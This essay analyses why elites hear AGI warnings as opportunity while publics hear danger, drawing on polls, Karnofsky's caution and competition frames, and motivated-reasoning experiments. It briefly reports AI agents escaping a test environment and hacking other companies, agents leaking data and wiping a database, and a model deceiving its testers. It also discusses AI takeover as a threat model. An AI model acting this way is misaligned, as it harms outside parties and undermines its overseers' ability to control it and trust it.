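# Why elites hear warnings about AGI as opportunity while publics hear danger

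## What does an AGI warning say, and what does it mean to hear opportunity in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build it. An AGI warning is a public statement that building it could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction. Several of the best-known warnings come from people who run or work for those companies. Some warnings concern superintelligence, a system that would outperform all people at nearly every mental task.

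Many investors, executives and officials have responded to the warnings by wanting to build AGI first. Surveys suggest that most of the public wants its development slowed. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), quoted a poll in which 64 percent of people opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proved safe, and 5 percent supported the current fast, unregulated development.

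Elites here are the people whose decisions affect whether and how anyone builds AGI. They fall into three groups: investors and executives, political leaders and security officials, and technical experts. The groups overlap and often disagree. Technical experts wrote many of the warnings, so not all elites can be hearing opportunity where others hear danger. Publics are ordinary citizens, as sampled in representative surveys.

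### Power and danger in the same sentence

An AGI warning usually makes two claims, that the technology will be enormously powerful and that building it could be disastrous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made both in one sentence of a January 2026 essay, writing that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield it (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). An open letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI labs signed in July 2026 starts in much the same way, saying that AI could bring "a dramatically better future" but that nobody can guarantee it. The blogger thezvi reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

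Other drafters have tried to keep the promise and the danger apart. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The preamble attributes the prospect of health and prosperity to "innovative AI tools" and the dangers, from economic obsolescence to extinction, to superintelligence alone. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A reader who accepts that division can have the benefits without superintelligence. But the preamble describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and to an investor, a system like that is a very attractive product.

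The shortest famous warning about AI is a single sentence, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it in May 2023. The signatories asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't mention power, but the comparison raises the subject, because no government wants a pandemic while several have gone to great lengths to get nuclear weapons. The sentence doesn't indicate which of the two AGI resembles.

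Some warnings alarm people by listing what AI could do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), his former colleague Evan Hubinger backed him up and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon meant his description to frighten people, but the head of an intelligence service could read it as a list of capabilities to acquire.

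The claim that AGI is dangerous also depends on the claim that it is powerful, but not the reverse. A system must be powerful to be able to kill everyone, so nobody can consistently be more confident of the danger than of the power. But a listener can accept that AGI will be powerful without accepting that it will kill anyone. A warning that only partly persuades someone therefore leaves them believing in AGI but not afraid of it.

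That person may still dislike the prospect. The technologist Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the writer Unger's observation that many people outside the tech industry see its idea of utopia as dystopian. If Unger is right, some members of the public don't need an argument about extinction to be alarmed, because they see the promised success itself as bad.

### Karnofsky's listener

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains how a warning can backfire. He imagines someone trying to make a friend care about AI risk. The speaker needs to convey that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. Power has to come first, because the friend will not worry about the hazards of something that seems unimportant. But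 power is also the easier idea to understand, so the friend grasps it and does not, or not yet, grasp the danger. The friend then sensibly reasons that if AI is going to matter this much, the right people and the right countries had better build it first, and rushes to help them.

In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has chosen the competition frame over the caution frame. Karnofsky (2021) describes both in *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the caution frame, the main question is whether a rush to powerful AI makes everyone lose, which could happen because AI systems develop goals of their own and push humanity aside, or because rival human groups race to seize power and make their control permanent. In the competition frame, the main question is which country or company gets there first, and with what values.

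The caution and competition frames lead to opposite advice. Someone in the caution frame wants more trust between the great powers and less money going into AI research. Someone in the competition frame wants the favoured country or lab to get more money and move as fast as possible, and often prefers an adversarial foreign policy. Karnofsky takes both frames seriously and points out that they can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a lead large enough to slow down later.

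He nevertheless expects the competition frame to win more converts than it deserves. People get more excited about "helping the good guys beat the bad guys" than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, and they are too sure which side is the good one. Speeding up a lab is lucrative and energising in a way that holding back is not. People can also easily picture falling behind a feared rival, while an AI system with its own goals sounds like a film plot. *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, a recent opinion piece in Talking Points Memo, makes a related complaint about vocabulary, arguing that once the White House talks of superintelligence as something America should lead in, people stop asking whether to build it and ask how to win.

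Karnofsky's story rests on the word of one well-placed observer, and outsiders can't check it. He says he has seen something like it happen in "multiple significant instances" and worries especially about people in national security, but he declines to give examples. People in the field tell similar stories about the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Karnofsky rejects the conclusion that the warnings have done more harm than good. He thinks that without them there would be almost no awareness of the risk and no community working on it, and that the extra time before dangerous AI arrived would not make up for that.

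His remedy is for warnings to explain how an AI system could turn on the people who built it. Listeners who understand this have much less reason to want to build it first. If they hear only that AI is dangerous, they can think of it like other weapons, which are dangerous mainly to whoever lacks them. If he is right, warnings that explain loss of control should produce fewer would-be builders than warnings that dwell on hacking and bioweapons, and researchers could test this.

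Karnofsky's friend misses half of the message, but sometimes the person giving the warning recommends competition outright. Amodei's January essay, as Semafor summarised it, describes three dangers: AI seizing power itself, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals using it to make bioweapons. He concludes that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, so a minister who responds by asking for a larger AI budget has not misunderstood him.

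### Doubters, gamblers and racers

"Hearing opportunity" can therefore mean quite different things, and it helps to have names for the people involved.

A doubter does not believe in the danger, or thinks it is very small. A fund manager, for example, might read a warning and buy shares in a chip company. She thinks the warning is probably right about power, but that the talk of extinction comes from clever people who have spent too long on one subject, and that engineers will fix the faults as they appear.

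A gambler believes in the danger but thinks the possible gain is worth it. For example, a wealthy man with a degenerative disease might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the chance that AGI finds him a cure at one in two. He funds a lab with full knowledge of the risk.

A racer also believes in the danger and would rather nobody built AGI. For example, a defence minister might be willing to sign a treaty against building it, but start a national programme because she is convinced that the country next door would sign and then cheat.

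A little arithmetic shows where they part ways. Let *p* be the probability that building AGI ends in catastrophe, *G* the value of success to the person deciding, and *L* the size of the loss, with a world in which nobody builds AGI counted as zero. Building is then worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The doubter passes this test because her *p* is low. The gambler can accept Hubinger's 10 percent and still pass if he judges the loss to be less than nine times the gain. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations will set *L* so high that they fail the test even with a tiny *p*. That person and the gambler could disagree about building AI even if they agreed on every fact about it.

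The racer fails the test but builds anyway, because she does not think holding back would prevent AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sets *G* at 1, *L* at 20 and *p* at 10 percent. Building is then worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 to her, which is worse than a world without AGI. But if she holds back, a less careful rival builds AGI with probability *q*, runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and keeps the gain, so holding back is worth −3*q* to her. If the first AGI built determines the outcome, building first is the better choice for her once *q* exceeds about 37 percent.

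A modest change in the risks would reverse her conclusion. Suppose that racing forces her to cut corners and raises her own risk to 20 percent, while a rival with no competitor could take his time and stay at 15. Building is now worth 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, and she does better to hold back even if she is certain that the rival will go ahead. This is the reasoning behind the caution frame, and much of the disagreement between the frames is about how much danger the race itself adds and how much safer one's own side really is.

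The AI companies' own position is often described in similar terms. The Axios report *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compares it to a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. That game fits gamblers better than racers. The minister in the example would stop if she were sure that her rival had stopped, so she is in what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt. She needs inspectors she can trust. Two gamblers in a prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties, since each would be tempted to carry on after the other had quit.

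Some signs suggest that the companies are closer to the minister's position. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and according to thezvi both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter. But a gambler could also endorse the letter, since doing so requires little sacrifice.

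Coxon distinguishes between his two former employers in a similar way. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which puts them near the doubters. At Anthropic, by his account in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), people understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He had just quit in protest and was hardly neutral, but he had firsthand knowledge of both companies.

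People do not always stay in one category. In September 2026, President Trump said of fears that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* recounts. In November he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that in the same interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about the 10 percent chance of destroying humanity that some industry leaders cite. Trump replied that China would have the technology, that the risk was not as real as people say, and that it could be managed. Later that month he came closer to weighing harms against benefits. The Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reported a speech in which he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements".

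The CBS interview does not establish that Trump is a racer. Someone who thinks the danger is slight does not need a rival to justify building; a rival only makes it more urgent. To find out, we would need to know whether he would stop if China verifiably did.

That question matters for anyone trying to change minds. Doubters differ from the alarmed in what they believe, so evidence of danger could persuade them. Gamblers differ in what they value or stand to receive, and they have already accepted the risk, so more evidence of it may not sway them. Racers differ in strategy, and they would change course if they had reason to think that others will hold back, or that hurrying makes their own project too dangerous.

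### Five explanations of the split

There are five main possible explanations for why elites and publics react so differently, and each implies a different mix of these people among elites.

- Material stakes: people who gain from AI come to believe that it is less dangerous, through motivated reasoning (reaching a belief because one wants it to be true, without noticing), and this would produce doubters.
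- Distance from the prize: publics expect little of the gain and cannot build AGI themselves, so only the danger concerns them, while elites who can expect a large share become gamblers.
- Role: a job's duties and training settle whether its holder reads a threat as something to acquire or something to stop, and jobs that reward staying ahead of a rival would produce racers.
- Perceived control: people who believe that they can steer the outcome, whether or not they can, would doubt the danger of their own project while fearing everyone else's, and so become racers too.
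- Exposure: people differ in how much they have learned about how AI systems work and how they could fail, and those who have learned about the power but not the failures, like Karnofsky's friend, would be doubters by omission.

Material stakes and distance from the prize are easy to confuse as explanations because both start with who profits, but surveys can distinguish them. If material stakes explain the split, investors should give lower probabilities of catastrophe than other people who know as much about AI. If distance explains it, investors and citizens could disagree about whether to build AGI even when they give the same probability.

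## How large is the split, and how firm is it?

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put the same questions to US adults and to AI experts in separate surveys. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the adults. A negative effect was expected by 35 percent of the adults and 15 percent of the experts.

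Pew's survey of the public is more reliable than its survey of experts. For the public, Pew questioned 5,410 people from a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and the margin of error is 1.6 points. For the experts, it listed everyone who had spoken or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, found 8,377 who seemed to live in the United States, and got answers from 1,013 of them, a response rate of 12 percent. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it. Experts who were tired of arguing about AI's dangers or too busy building things may have ignored the email.

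Pew's respondents are also an unusual elite. Two-thirds worked at universities, a fifth worked at private companies, and 40 percent were still students. They are technical experts, but few of them will decide whether anyone builds AGI. Pew also asked them about AI in general rather than AGI, and someone can look forward to better medical scans without wanting a machine that is smarter than everyone.

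Pew also asked a question closer to the subject of the warnings, whether AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Pew found that 35 percent of adults and 20 percent of experts thought this extremely or very likely. That 15-point gap is much smaller than the 39-point one. The groups differed more in how many thought major harm unlikely (46 percent of experts and 18 percent of adults). But "major harm" is vague, so some respondents may have pictured extinction and others car crashes.

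Experts and the public hardly differ on whom to trust with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 59 percent of adults and 55 percent of experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Most people in both groups also lacked confidence in the government to regulate it, and both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much. Experts can expect AI to benefit the country and still want its developers restrained.

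### Executives and investors

Pew did not survey investors. Just Capital, an organisation that promotes responsible business, has polled investors, corporate leaders and the public three times on whether AI will be a net benefit to society within five years. *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers the first two rounds, and *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers the third.

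| Expect a net benefit | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |

In these figures, the public trailed corporate leaders by 35 points in the autumn and by 20 in April, when it came within 6 points of investors. Much of that narrowing may come from a change in who was surveyed. In the autumn, Just Capital used a representative sample of adults. From January it left out anyone who neither used AI nor had any interest in it, which in April removed about a fifth of the people its pollster approached.

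If 70 percent of the four-fifths of adults with some interest in AI expect a net benefit, they make up 56 percent of all adults. If one in ten of the uninterested adults left out would have agreed, they add another 2 points, for a total of 58 percent, the same as in the autumn. That assumption is plausible because people with no interest in AI probably don't expect much good from it. Public opinion may therefore not have moved at all.

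The elite samples are small. Just Capital surveyed 105 corporate leaders and about 100 investors in April, and even in a random sample of 100, a figure like 76 percent could be off by 8 points in either direction. The investors in the first round were members of a charitable foundation and guests at one of its events, while a research firm recruited the later ones. The rise from 80 to 94 percent therefore means little. The fall from 94 to 76 is more meaningful, because the same firm recruited both groups and the drop is too large to be explained by chance alone.

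The share of investors who were highly concerned about safety rose from 50 percent to 62 percent between January and April, and Just Capital suggests that a run of alarming events caused the rise. In those months, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Autonomous AI agents leaked data and wiped a database, and a memo about how AI might damage the economy circulated in the financial world. If Just Capital is right, investors heard something like a warning and became more worried. But they were also reading about cost overruns and disappointing productivity gains, which could lower their opinion of AI without making it seem dangerous.

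Investors, like the other two groups, put safety and security at the top of their concerns in all three rounds, well above the fear that the United States will fall behind. In January, 18 percent of investors were highly concerned about falling behind, compared with 27 percent of the public. Investors and corporate leaders were also more likely to tell Just Capital that AI should face more oversight than social media, at 79 and 78 percent, compared with 59 percent of the public.

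By "safety" Just Capital meant accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. All three groups named misinformation and malicious use as the biggest threats and ranked loss of control lower, so the poll doesn't show that the executives share Geoffrey Hinton's fears. Most of these executives also run companies that buy AI from someone else. The few people who fund and direct the leading AI labs might answer quite differently.

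### A public that is unhappy and unsure

Other pollsters have found the public turning against AI, while Just Capital found it warming up. A poll by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, found that nearly four in ten American adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent to 27, ending two years of slow improvement. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. None of these pollsters asked Just Capital's question, and someone could think AI is harmful now but will be good in five years. Still, they made like-for-like comparisons from one year to the next, which Just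 Capital could not do for the public.

The share of people who seem unhappy with AI depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 percent thought the effect was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. A few weeks later, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found 57 percent calling AI bad for society and 42 percent calling it good, with almost nobody in between, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half the country is unlikely to have made up its mind between the two polls, so many people probably have a leaning that they state only if pressed.

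Fear of extinction varies with the wording in the same way. A third of Americans in the ABC poll saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, so the ABC figure is the better guide to how many believe roughly what the starkest warnings say. Even so, people differ on what counts as a "high" risk. Evan Hubinger considered his estimate of above 10 percent reason enough for alarm, but a respondent might call that risk low.

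Young people have apparently gone from being more favourable to AI than their elders to being less so. In 2024 McClain and colleagues found adults under 30 the most favourable of any age group, with 19 percent more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, against 4 percent of those aged 65 and over. By October 2026, according to The Pulse of NH, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is unknown, but an opinion that can reverse in two years among the people who grew up with the technology is not firmly held.

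### Slower, and ahead of China

Support for a slower pace is much steadier. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that the pace was too fast.

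CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in mid-September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more people worried about what humans would do with the models. Yet most also thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China does.

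Many members of the public accept the competition frame. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all.

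These people seem to want AI development to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China. Some may not have noticed the conflict, since pollsters usually ask about speed and about China in separate questions. Others could consistently want both, either because they want both countries to slow down with America still in front, or because they think a lead would give the leader room to be careful, as Karnofsky's cautious strategist does. That view is harder to hold for anyone who thinks America is behind, and Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of adults believe China is more advanced, while 12 percent believe the United States is.

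When pollsters make people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose care. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

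Polls from before the current alarm look similar. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution, commissioned YouGov to survey American voters. Vox reported that in August 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In September the institute tested five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does, and according to Vox a majority rejected each one. For example, 67 percent favoured limits on how powerful AI models can become, even if American companies might fall behind.

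One question from the institute's June 2024 poll suggests what people who want both things might have in mind. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50 percent of voters wanted America to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Twenty-three percent wanted America to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

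The institute is an advocacy group, so its wording deserves suspicion. In the same poll, it described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would vote against. But Fox News and Reuters had no such cause to promote, and their respondents chose caution by similar margins, so the institute's wording cannot have changed the result very much. The contrast with 2026 comes from how the polls asked about China. When the institute asked people to weigh safety against competition with China, the public seemed hardly to see AI as a competition. CBS and Pew asked about China by itself and found that view widespread.

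The public, then, has a clear order of priorities but still responds to talk of a race. A politician who offers both safety and leadership can expect most people to agree. One who says that safety requires giving up the lead will lose some of them, and these polls don't show how many would stay if a Chinese system were visibly ahead.

### Disliking AI is not a reaction to a warning

Nearly all of these figures measure what people think of AI rather than how they respond to warnings about it. An executive who expects AI to benefit society may have formed that opinion years before anyone warned him that it could kill him, and a citizen who dislikes AI may be thinking of her electricity bill.

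To measure how elites and the public react to a warning, researchers have to give both groups the same one and compare each group with similar people who did not get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of executives and 58 percent of citizens start out optimistic about AI, and that a warning lowers those figures to 85 and 53 percent. The gap stays at 32 points, so the two groups still disagree about AI, but they have reacted to the warning in the same way. Researchers could say that executives heard opportunity and citizens heard danger only if the warning made executives keener to build AI and citizens less keen.

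In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments on the public, with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already does, or played up its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them considerably more than catastrophe did throughout.

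Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to address a different question, whether extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI is doing now, as critics had complained. The results count against that complaint and also show that ordinary readers can take a warning at face value. But a reader who becomes more worried may still want her own country to build AGI first, so greater worry does not by itself show support for slowing down. Researchers could test this by adding questions about the pace of development and about China. They could also show the same headlines to officials and fund managers to see whether elites respond differently.

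The events of September 2026 were a rough natural experiment in how warnings affect public opinion. Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed news of the companies' call. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times. With samples of this size, a 3-point change could easily be due to chance. The warnings either influenced few people or influenced people who were already against AI.

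Elites may respond to a warning much as everyone else does. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and members of the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two. Information that moves ordinary people tends to move politicians and officials in the same direction and by a similar amount. Few of those experiments can have involved anything like AGI, which could bring both vast profits and extinction, and Kertzer's elites were not venture capitalists. Still, his result puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that elites hear warnings in a fundamentally different way, and a gap in general optimism is not enough to show that they do.

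### How much of the gap comes from who elites are?

Elites are richer, better educated and more often male than the public, and each of these differences could affect how someone feels about AI. Part of the gap may therefore be a composition effect, meaning that it comes from the kinds of people in each group rather than from their jobs. Kertzer examined 43 years of surveys on American foreign policy and found that many of the gaps between leaders and the public came from demographic differences rather than from expertise.

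Part of the gap may reflect the larger share of men among the experts. Of the experts that McClain and colleagues surveyed, 74 percent were men and 21 percent were women. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women among all adults. If the expert sample had contained as many women as men, its overall figure would have been 49.5 percent, halfway between 63 and 36, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 32.

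Reversing the calculation, by giving the public the experts' higher share of men, raises the public's figure only from 17 percent to about 20, which narrows the gap by 3 points. The two results differ because sex makes more difference among experts than among the public. Most of the gap remains either way. Even female experts, at 36 percent, are considerably more optimistic than men in the general public, at 22 percent.

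Other differences matter at least as much. Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults are the most optimistic group in the public survey, with 31 percent expecting a positive effect (Pew's estimate covers only those who speak English). If the public had the experts' racial mix, its figure would rise from 17 percent to about 24. The experts were also young, but matching their ages adds only about a point, and might lower the figure today because young people have become more negative about AI since 2024. If the effects of sex, race and age added up fully, the public would reach about 28 percent, half the experts' figure. That estimate doesn't account for education, where the two groups differ most. Among the experts, 86 percent had a postgraduate degree.

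Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide some evidence on class in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In their study, about 14,000 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to companies, and worked at the national or the international level. People were 12 points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first, though the strength of this preference varied by country. Respondents with high incomes, good degrees and managerial or professional jobs also leaned towards safety, but less strongly.

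Most of those respondents were presumably professionals such as dentists and accountants, with no say over AGI. Some of the enthusiasm for innovation among elites may therefore just be what prosperous graduates tend to think. But they were also keener than others to put governments in charge instead of companies. That fits Just Capital's finding about oversight, but not the idea that comfortable people want the industry left alone.

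Support for the competition frame also varies by sex, education and age. Pew Research Center found that half of men and half of people with a bachelor's degree thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 36 percent of women and 39 percent of people without a degree. Age made the biggest difference, with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. A committee of older male graduates, which is not rare in national security, would therefore lean towards racing even before receiving any intelligence briefings.

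Older research on risk suggests that being male may be connected to whatever makes elites optimistic, although adjusting for sex treats the two as separate. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz asked Americans about many environmental and health hazards and found, as others had, that men rated the risks lower than women did. But the difference came mainly from white men, and largely from about 30 percent of them who thought nearly everything was safe. These men were better educated, earned more and trusted the authorities more than other people did. Non-white men gave answers much closer to women's.

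Biology cannot easily explain that pattern. Flynn and his colleagues suggested that such men see less risk because they do more to create and manage technology and benefit more from it. If the same is true of AI, then controlling for sex also removes part of the effect of power and profit, and the remaining 32 points understate how much a person's position matters.

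## Do material stakes change what elites believe?

Someone who owns shares in an AI company, draws a salary from one or runs a department whose budget depends on AI has a reason to hope that AGI is safe. According to the material stakes explanation, that hope lowers their estimate of the danger. For example, someone who would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if they had nothing to gain might sincerely put it at 5 percent instead. The explanation does not cover executives who privately believe 20 percent but tell reporters 5, or people who recognize the danger and accept it for the sake of the gain.

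People reach beliefs that suit their interests through motivated reasoning, which needs ambiguous evidence. Suppose an investor reads about an AI system that deceived its testers. She would like the finding to be wrong, so she looks for a flaw and finds one, as a determined reader usually can. The testers had practically invited the system to lie. Then she reads that a new training method makes systems more honest. That experiment has flaws too, but she does not look for them. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. After a year, the investor has a dozen objections to the alarming research and hardly any to the reassuring research, and her low estimate of the risk seems to her to follow from the evidence.

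Ziva Kunda, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 1990, stressed that people can believe what they like only if they have a case that would persuade a neutral observer. That leaves plenty of room for bias about AGI, since nobody can yet check how it will turn out.

Like everyone else, the investor doesn't want to die, so she would have a strong motive to disbelieve warnings of extinction even if she owned no shares. If wishful thinking were only about survival, it would reassure the public as much as it reassures elites. But the investor also wants to profit from her shares. People who work on AI have a further wish not to put others in danger, which most citizens can satisfy without thinking about it.

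### Farmers, bakers and litigants

An experimenter has to assign stakes at random to find out whether a stake by itself can change a belief. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) did this with 145 Oxford students. He told some that they were farmers who would sell wheat on day 100, and the others that they were bakers who would buy it. Everyone saw the same 12 charts of past prices and predicted the price on day 100, which could be between £4,000 and £16,000. The students earned £1 in real money for every £1,000 of imaginary profit, and up to £1 more for an accurate prediction.

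On average, the farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. Nobody's self-image depends on the price of wheat, so the students seem to have expected high or low prices simply because they would gain from them. The gap was larger for charts that the students as a whole found harder to predict, and more confident students were more biased. But £452 is only about 4 percent of the range of possible prices.

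Some economists think that people weigh the comfort of a rosy belief against the consequences of acting on it, which implies that the bias should shrink as those consequences get worse. The head of an AI lab, who could die of his own mistake, should then be especially unlikely to fool himself. When Mayraz raised the top bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5, however, the gap did not shrink. A £5 bonus matters far less than survival, so this result doesn't settle the matter for the head of the lab. But an ordinary shareholder loses almost nothing by holding a false belief about AGI, because her few shares do not decide whether anyone builds it.

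Mayraz's own model gives a sense of how far a stake might move someone. In it, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with how much they would gain from it. With only two outcomes, catastrophe and success, the model reduces to

*b*/(1 − *b*) = *e*^(−*ψS*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe that the person would give with nothing at stake, *b* is the probability they actually believe, *S* is how much better off they would be after success than after catastrophe, and *ψ* is how prone they are to wishful thinking. A stake therefore divides the odds of catastrophe by some number, which has to be large to turn an alarmed person into a doubter. Suppose that owning shares halves the odds. Someone who would have said 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) now says 11 percent (1 to 8) and is only somewhat less alarmed. To bring them down to 1 percent,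 the shares would have to divide the odds by about 25.

Researchers have found larger effects when people have to weigh a lot of conflicting testimony, which is closer to what a reader of AI research does. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave business students 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. The students knew that both sides had the same papers and that a judge had already ruled on them. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and was offered a reward for guessing well. In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, when the actual award was $30,560.

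In an earlier version, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the papers and others only afterwards. Pairs who learned their sides first settled less often. Autor (2006) gives the reasoning behind the design in a set of lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. People can process information in a biased way more easily than they can change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If the same holds for AI, a job at an AI company should affect the beliefs of people who first studied the dangers as employees more than the beliefs of people who had made up their minds before they joined.

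The size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that earlier version in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, partly because self-serving judgments of the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. Experience probably does not remove the bias, since Stark and Milyavsky report earlier findings that practising lawyers are prone to it as well as law students. But the $21,783 gap is more likely to overstate than understate the usual effect of a stake.

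The lawsuit experiments also suggest a remedy. Babcock and colleagues asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96 percent of the pairs settled, compared with 65 percent of the others. Telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Researchers could try the same exercise with AI executives, asking half of them to write down how their own safety plans might fail before they estimate the risk. If stakes make people overlook evidence, that half should give higher estimates.

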